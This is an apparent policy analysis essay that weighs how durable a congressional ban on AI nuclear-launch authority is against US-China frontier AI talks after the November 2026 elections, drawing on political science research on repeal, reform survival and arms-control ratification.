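Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. Some of their proposals would limit AI development much more than the talks have. In a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen about the race for Senate majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a "day-one plan" to regulate AI and proposed a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. He did not mention talks with China.

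That proposal is almost the opposite of what Banks wants, since he thinks America must build this kind of AI before China does. If Congress banned building it in the United States, the ban's supporters would need either an agreement with Beijing or a convincing reason to accept the risk that China would keep building it.

In an early December interview with Popli (2026), *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, Slotkin called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. She also proposed a bipartisan committee from both chambers, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Halting chip sales might slow China while American companies paused, but it would not stop Chinese developers from using the chips they already had.

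James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who had not signed the September letter, made a more modest case on November 5, two days after the elections. He called for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). He argued that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) presents his call as one for the new Congress. In May, Lankford had also cited threats to both countries, so protection from shared dangers may be the easiest basis for a request that members of both parties would sign.

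## What makes a policy outlast a president, and is that a good test here?

A policy is most likely to outlast a president when only a new law can undo it, both parties accept it, complying with it is easy, organized groups benefit from it, and no foreign government can end it. The launch ban in the Senate committee's draft would meet most of these conditions if it became law, while frontier AI talks meet few. But durability is more useful for deciding how to write a policy than for deciding which policy to pursue, since a rule may last simply because it changes little.

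### How often Congress undoes its own work

William Howell and Christopher Berry studied all 2,059 federal programs created between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programs changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties, and unusually many ended in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

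New programs are the most vulnerable. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, described research by Berry, Howell and Barry Burden in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4 or 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1 percent chance of ending. At that rate, a third to two-fifths of new programs would change or end within a decade. Programs older than that were much more likely to continue unchanged. The programs studied mostly spend money, so these figures are only a rough guide to a rule about nuclear launch or a series of meetings.

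Repeals of major laws follow a similar pattern. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking*, used old newspapers and reference books to list major repeals from 1877 to 2012, then used survival analysis to study how long laws lasted. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995 under those conditions, a typical increase in party unity would have roughly tripled the chance of repeal.

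Even so, repeal is difficult. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, reports that in 60 years of bills, repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals of existing programs. Sponsors of a new law can add provisions to win over doubtful members, but a repeal mostly offers a choice between the current law and whatever came before it. The risk of repeal is greatest in a law's first ten years. A launch ban enacted this winter would therefore have to survive the 2028 and 2032 presidential elections before it was relatively safe.

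Bipartisan support does not protect a law from every kind of change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that later Congresses amended laws sooner when a diverse coalition had written them. Strong, unified coalitions could write laws that were harder to change. But Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that passed with only the majority party's votes than one that half of each party supported.

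The two findings are compatible because amendment and repeal are different outcomes. Both sides have reason to amend a compromise, while the side that loses a party-line vote has reason to repeal the law. If this applies to the launch ban, Republican support would make repeal less likely but would not prevent a later Congress from adding an exception. The Coons–Reed wording would make an exception easy to add.

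A policy can also survive without having made much difference, if it would have come about anyway. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* examines more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so chance largely determined the result. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, but so were just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed, because voters or legislators had adopted them later. Passing the original vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force a century later by about 40 percentage points, half of what the survival rate alone might suggest.

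In a smaller set of cases from Congress, Freitas-Groff found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. This has already happened with the nuclear rule. Ted Lieu's amendment to the fiscal 2024 NDAA failed, and a statement of policy passed a year later.

### Why some reforms hold and others unravel

In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik argued that policies last when they build a coalition with a stake in them, encourage investments that are hard to reverse and weaken their opponents. His book *Reforms at Risk* covers taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. According to Brown University, its main claim is that lasting reforms break up the old set of interests around a policy and change the politics of that policy.

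Federal procurement reform did only half of this. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes how the changes won support from career staff and from technology vendors that had not previously sold to the government. The reforms also abolished a special forum for disputes over computer contracts. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had more to gain from exposing scandals than from defending officials who took risks. Patashnik concluded that a more innovative purchasing culture never took hold.

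The Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health law, survived but lost important parts. Patashnik lists a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to control costs among the provisions Congress repealed. Scheffler (2024) attributes such losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that help a law pass but can make it easier to undo. Supporters of the nuclear rule made a similar trade in 2024 when they accepted a statement of policy instead of a ban.

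Some scholars give supporters' groups less credit. Patashnik and Zelizer warn in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that scholars have underestimated how fragile inherited commitments are, and that reforms often fail to create the political support they need. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that the state policies created their own support. The policies lasted mainly because people stopped thinking about them after the vote.

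This disagreement matters for the launch ban, which creates no contracts, benefits or jobs. The ban would be vulnerable if lasting policies need organized supporters. If they need only inattention, it would be fairly safe as long as nobody important wanted AI to make launch decisions. Frontier AI talks cannot rely on inattention, because officials have to keep scheduling meetings and answering messages.

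### Two reversals

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. President Obama treated the deal as a political commitment, so he did not seek the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could still have passed a resolution of disapproval, but 42 senators, all Democrats or independents allied with them, blocked it. No Republican in either chamber voted for the deal.

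President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 on his own authority, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Few American companies had much to lose by then. Boeing had agreed to sell Iran 80 airliners but had not delivered any. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. When Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it, but Biden could not give one.

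Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI needed no foreign partner, but it lasted less than 15 months. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national security, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

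Part of Biden's policy survived. The Trump administration kept the institute that the Commerce Department had set up to test AI models, but changed its name and emphasis. The institute had staff and working relationships with companies, and its tests were useful to an administration that wanted to compare American and Chinese models, while the reporting duty had no similar appeal.

Executive orders can outlast a presidency, even though the AI order did not. Freitas-Groff mentions research showing that presidents repeal executive orders even less often than states repealed the policies in the referendum data. Most orders attract little attention, but Trump had campaigned against the AI order. A little-noticed order telling officials to staff the incident channel might therefore last longer than a prominent agreement with Xi.

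### Hawks, doves and the price of an agreement

Opposition at home may depend on which president talks to a rival. In spring 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) told a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about an imaginary president facing tense relations with China in 2027. They randomly varied the president's party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. Half the respondents read that he had removed troops from the Arctic and canceled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had left policy unchanged.

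The conciliatory gesture increased disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but respondents still penalized the dove.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) reports a hawk's advantage across a series of such experiments. Voters had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk chose it, and they came to see that hawk as a moderate. On this evidence, a dovish successor could lose more public support than Trump for the same contact with Beijing. The difference would probably be smaller for an incident channel, because sending a warning is a much smaller concession than withdrawing troops and because a successor would be continuing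 a policy rather than starting it.

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a dove can usually make the same agreement as a hawk but has to concede more to win support for it in Congress. The hawk's advantage may not always extend to Trump. When he prepared to meet North Korea's leader in 2018, the three scholars publicly doubted that he could count on it.

Their mathematical model explains why. Each politician weighs money saved on defense against influence abroad:

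*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values influence abroad, which is higher for hawks. Suppose each country spends 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.2, the United States saves 0.1 but its share of influence falls from one-half to one-third. A politician whose *g* is below 0.6 would still prefer the cut.

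A dovish president might therefore propose the treaty even after learning that the rival would cheat. Most legislators do not know the rival's intentions, so the president's proposal alone does little to reassure them. A hawkish legislator with access to the same intelligence can reassure them by endorsing the treaty, because a hawk would not want it if the rival were going to cheat. The president can win this endorsement by offering something in return, and it remains persuasive even if everyone knows about the bargain.

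Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear arms treaties to test their model. Nixon and George W. Bush easily got their treaties approved. Carter came close to winning enough votes by promising more defense spending, but a series of crises made a treaty with the Soviet Union look too dangerous. Obama won approval of the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernization of nuclear weapons.

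A future Democratic president who wanted a binding AI agreement with China might have to make similar concessions to Republicans, perhaps tighter export controls or more military spending. The current talks require no such concessions because they do not need a vote. But the 17 Democratic senators who asked for a formal agreement would need Republican votes if that agreement became a treaty.

Opinion polls are a weaker guide to whether these policies will last. Just before the New START vote, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found majority support for the treaty, but 83 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Patashnik also discounts polls taken when a law passes, because people often form opinions on complex and obscure subjects only after they see the results. He makes an exception for prominent issues. Voters liked the health law's protection for people with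 existing illnesses and disliked its requirement to buy insurance, and the protection outlasted the requirement.

Question wording would probably affect poll results more for the talks than for the nuclear rule. "Should a person decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon?" describes the rule fairly completely. In "Should the United States cooperate with China on AI?", cooperation could mean sending an emergency warning, sharing research or pausing development, and someone might support the first and oppose the other two. Even if a large majority supported the nuclear rule, that would not show that voters would punish a member of Congress who weakened it.

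### Five criteria for durability

The studies and the two reversals suggest five things to check. The table applies them to the launch ban as if Congress had enacted it, and to the talks as they stand.

| Criterion | Iran deal, 2015 | Executive order on AI, 2023 | Launch ban | Frontier AI talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Weak: political commitment | Weak: a successor could revoke it | Strong: a new law would have to change it | Weak: announcements by two governments |
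| Breadth of the coalition | Narrow: no Republican votes | Narrow: Republican platform opposed it | Fairly broad, though no vote has tested it | Mixed: Trump, many Democrats and a few Republicans |
| Cost of compliance | Moderate: lifting sanctions | Moderate: company reports | Very low | Low for alerts; very high for a pause |
| Groups that gain | Few with much to lose | Few for the reporting duty | Few | Few for the AI work; more for stable trade |
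| Dependence on a foreign partner | Complete | None | None | Complete |

Legal form matters most when a new president dislikes a policy, but a policy can last without a permanent law. Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment every year since 2011, although it would lapse if members did nothing. Annual renewal requires steady support, whereas a permanent ban can survive when nobody is paying attention.

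The ban scores lowest on whether there are groups that benefit from it. Arms control organizations would defend it, but they have less influence than the companies and local interests behind a weapons program. The low cost of compliance partly makes up for this, because no organized group loses money under the ban.

Trade could give the AI talks more defenders than AI alone would attract. Because the same officials handle both, exporters have a reason to want the meetings to continue, though they have no particular reason to care whether an incident alert works. If the trade relationship collapsed, the AI talks could lose their meetings and these supporters at the same time.

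The nuclear agenda has a diplomatic part that is no more secure, since the 2024 Lima statement depended on both governments.

### The argument for choosing what will last

Supporters of the durability test point out that time and political capital are limited. A congressional office that spends a year on a launch ban has less time for funding talks with China. If a new president ends the talks after a few months, much of the work behind them is lost, and the officials who built the contacts may leave government.

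A reversal can also make the next agreement harder to reach. After one president left a deal that another had signed, Iran asked Biden to promise that future presidents would not do the same, which the American system did not allow him to do. Chinese officials have their own example of a reversal, since the Geneva dialogue lapsed before Trump's administration started a new one with different people.

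Doubts about a policy's future can weaken it while it is still in force. According to Maltzman and Shipan's project description, published by the grant database Grantome, rational actors will not invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to change. For example, if an AI company's managers think the channel with China will close in January 2029, they may not hire a team to report serious incidents at any hour and may instead assign the job to an employee who already has other duties. Alerts would then be delayed in 2027, while the channel was still open.

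These are good reasons to make policies harder to reverse. If lawmakers must limit some programs to a few years, Patashnik advises them to choose programs that will quickly win strong defenders, and to make those with scattered or weak beneficiaries as permanent as possible. The launch ban's beneficiaries are scattered or weak, so its supporters should want permanent language, not a clause that Congress has to renew. For the talks, the equivalent would be career staff, a budget and routine tests of the channel, which a new administration might keep even if it disliked the summits that produced them.

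The test is less convincing as a way to choose between the two agendas.

### What the test leaves out

A launch ban could survive for decades without preventing anything. Suppose nine of ten possible future presidents have no wish to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The ban would survive under all nine and change nothing. The tenth wants an automatic launcher and has an even chance of persuading Congress to repeal the ban. The ban's average chance of surviving across the ten is 95 percent, but it is only 50 percent under the one president who wants to do what the ban prohibits.

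The ban might still be useful in less dramatic ways. Pentagon officials could automate the launch process step by step without any president asking for an automatic launcher, and a ban would give a lawyer or an inspector a reason to stop them. It would also make a reckless president ask Congress in public to change it. A high survival rate does not measure these benefits.

Talks can be valuable even if they end. If an alert in 2027 stopped Beijing from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, that benefit would remain even if a later president closed the channel. The Iran deal is a partial example. Before it collapsed, Iran had shipped more than 25,000 pounds of low-enriched uranium out of the country. The Obama administration estimated that the deal's limits had lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from a few months to about a year.

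Forecasts of political support may last less than a year. In April 2026, Bessent was mocking Sanders for inviting Chinese experts to discuss AI. By mid-September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The administration had shown little interest in talks with China during 2025, but one new model changed that. Someone who applied the durability test in January, before that change, would probably have dismissed the talks as finished.

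A serious AI accident could increase support for talks just as quickly, and a spying scandal could destroy it. Events could also change support for the nuclear rule, though to a lesser degree. If China appeared to gain an advantage by automating part of its nuclear forces, some members of Congress who now see no downside to the ban might reconsider.

The test also covers only one of the two governments. Beijing suspended climate talks and several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then the House speaker, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to the island. Neither decision depended on an American election, and strong support in Congress would not have protected frontier AI talks from a similar one.

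Chinese leaders do not face voters as an American president does. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that in autocracies without real elections, doves should make peace more successfully than hawks, because they are more motivated to cooperate and have less need to win over a doubtful public. If this applies to China, the talks depend heavily on whether Xi and his eventual successor want them. If they did not, an American hawk's advantage at home would help little.

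### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Assume that both policies are working in January 2027, two years before the next president takes office. Each then either ends on the new president's first day or lasts for that president's full four-year term. The value of a policy over the six years is:

yearly benefit × (2 + 4 × chance of survival)

The yearly benefit counts only what the policy adds to what would have happened without it. If the launch ban has a benefit of 1 unit a year and a 90 percent chance of survival, its value is 1 × (2 + 3.6), or 5.6 units. If the talks have a benefit of 3 units a year and a 30 percent chance of survival, their value is 3 × (2 + 1.2), or 9.6 units. The talks therefore have the higher value, even though they are less likely to last.

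Each row in this table makes one change to those starting values.

| Change | Launch ban | Talks | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 9.6 | Talks |
| Count only the years after January 2029 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Tie |
| Talks are certain to end in January 2029 | 5.6 | 6.0 | Talks |
| Talks bring only 1.5 units a year | 5.6 | 4.8 | Ban |
| The ban adds only 0.1 units a year | 0.56 | 9.6 | Talks |
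| A reversal of either policy costs 8 units of credibility | 4.8 | 4.0 | Ban |
| A campaign has a 40 percent chance of securing the ban and a 10 percent chance of securing the talks | 2.24 | 0.96 | Ban |

If the chances of survival stay at their starting values, the ranking changes when the talks' yearly benefit falls below 1.75 times the ban's, or when a reversal reduces credibility by more than about 6.7 units, which is more than two years of the talks' benefit. If a durability test ignores the first two years, the talks' clear lead becomes a tie.

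The last row may matter most to advocates, who control neither Trump nor Xi. A small group could plausibly persuade negotiators to keep a clause in the NDAA, but would find it much harder to make two presidents continue a dialogue. If the campaign for the ban had a 40 percent chance of success, the campaign for talks would need more than a 23 percent chance to be worth more. Advocates' greater influence over the nuclear rule is a better argument for working on it than its durability alone, though this argument would fail if the ban added almost nothing to current Pentagon policy.

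Better forecasts of survival would help less than better estimates of the yearly benefits. The talks are worth 6 units if they are certain to fail and 18 if they are certain to survive, a factor of three. Estimates of the yearly benefits could easily differ by a factor of ten or more among people who disagree about whether the talks would prevent a disaster, or whether the Pentagon would ever automate a launch decision without a ban.

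### What the midterms change

From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers and chair the committees that write the annual defense bill, the NDAA. This helps the nuclear rule because Democrats have led most of the work on it. If the current Congress enacts its NDAA before the session ends, the present negotiators will decide whether it includes the launch ban. If that bill expires, Democrats could put the ban in both chambers' new drafts and might add Gillibrand's limits on nuclear targeting.

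They would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A broader ban would be more likely to meet resistance than the narrow one that Republicans accepted in committee. The timing could also affect how long the text remains unchanged. The project report on Grantome found that laws passed under divided government were amended sooner. A ban enacted next year would come from a divided government, unlike one enacted by the current Congress.

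The new Democratic majority is unlikely to repeal section 1638, the existing statement of policy, because it passed with Democratic support and Trump could veto a repeal of anything he wanted to keep. Democrats do fit part of Ragusa and Birkhead's description of a party ready to undo its rivals' laws, having spent six of the last ten chamber terms in the minority. A launch ban would face a bigger test if Republicans regained full control after 2028 and the military wanted an exception.

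The elections affect the talks less, because Trump and his officials will run them until January 2029. A Democratic Congress can pay for technical staff, hold hearings on the incident channel and require American companies to report serious incidents. Its hearings could also cover specific targets, such as water authorities. Representative James Walkinshaw mentioned these when he called for a permanent dialogue, according to Robles and DiMolfetta.

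Democratic control could also make the talks more partisan. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, legislators from the other party benefit from denying a president a success, even when they might otherwise like the agreement. Democrats who want an AI agreement with China may therefore be reluctant to praise one that Trump negotiates. If they instead demand a pause on advanced models in exchange for their support, Republicans who now accept an alert channel may come to see it as the first step toward a pause.

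Democrats could also strain the talks by passing tighter chip controls. Trump might veto such a bill to protect his dealings with Xi, or sign it and let Bessent deal with Beijing's response. Either way, the AI channel's future would depend partly on a chip dispute that the negotiators have tried to keep out of the talks.
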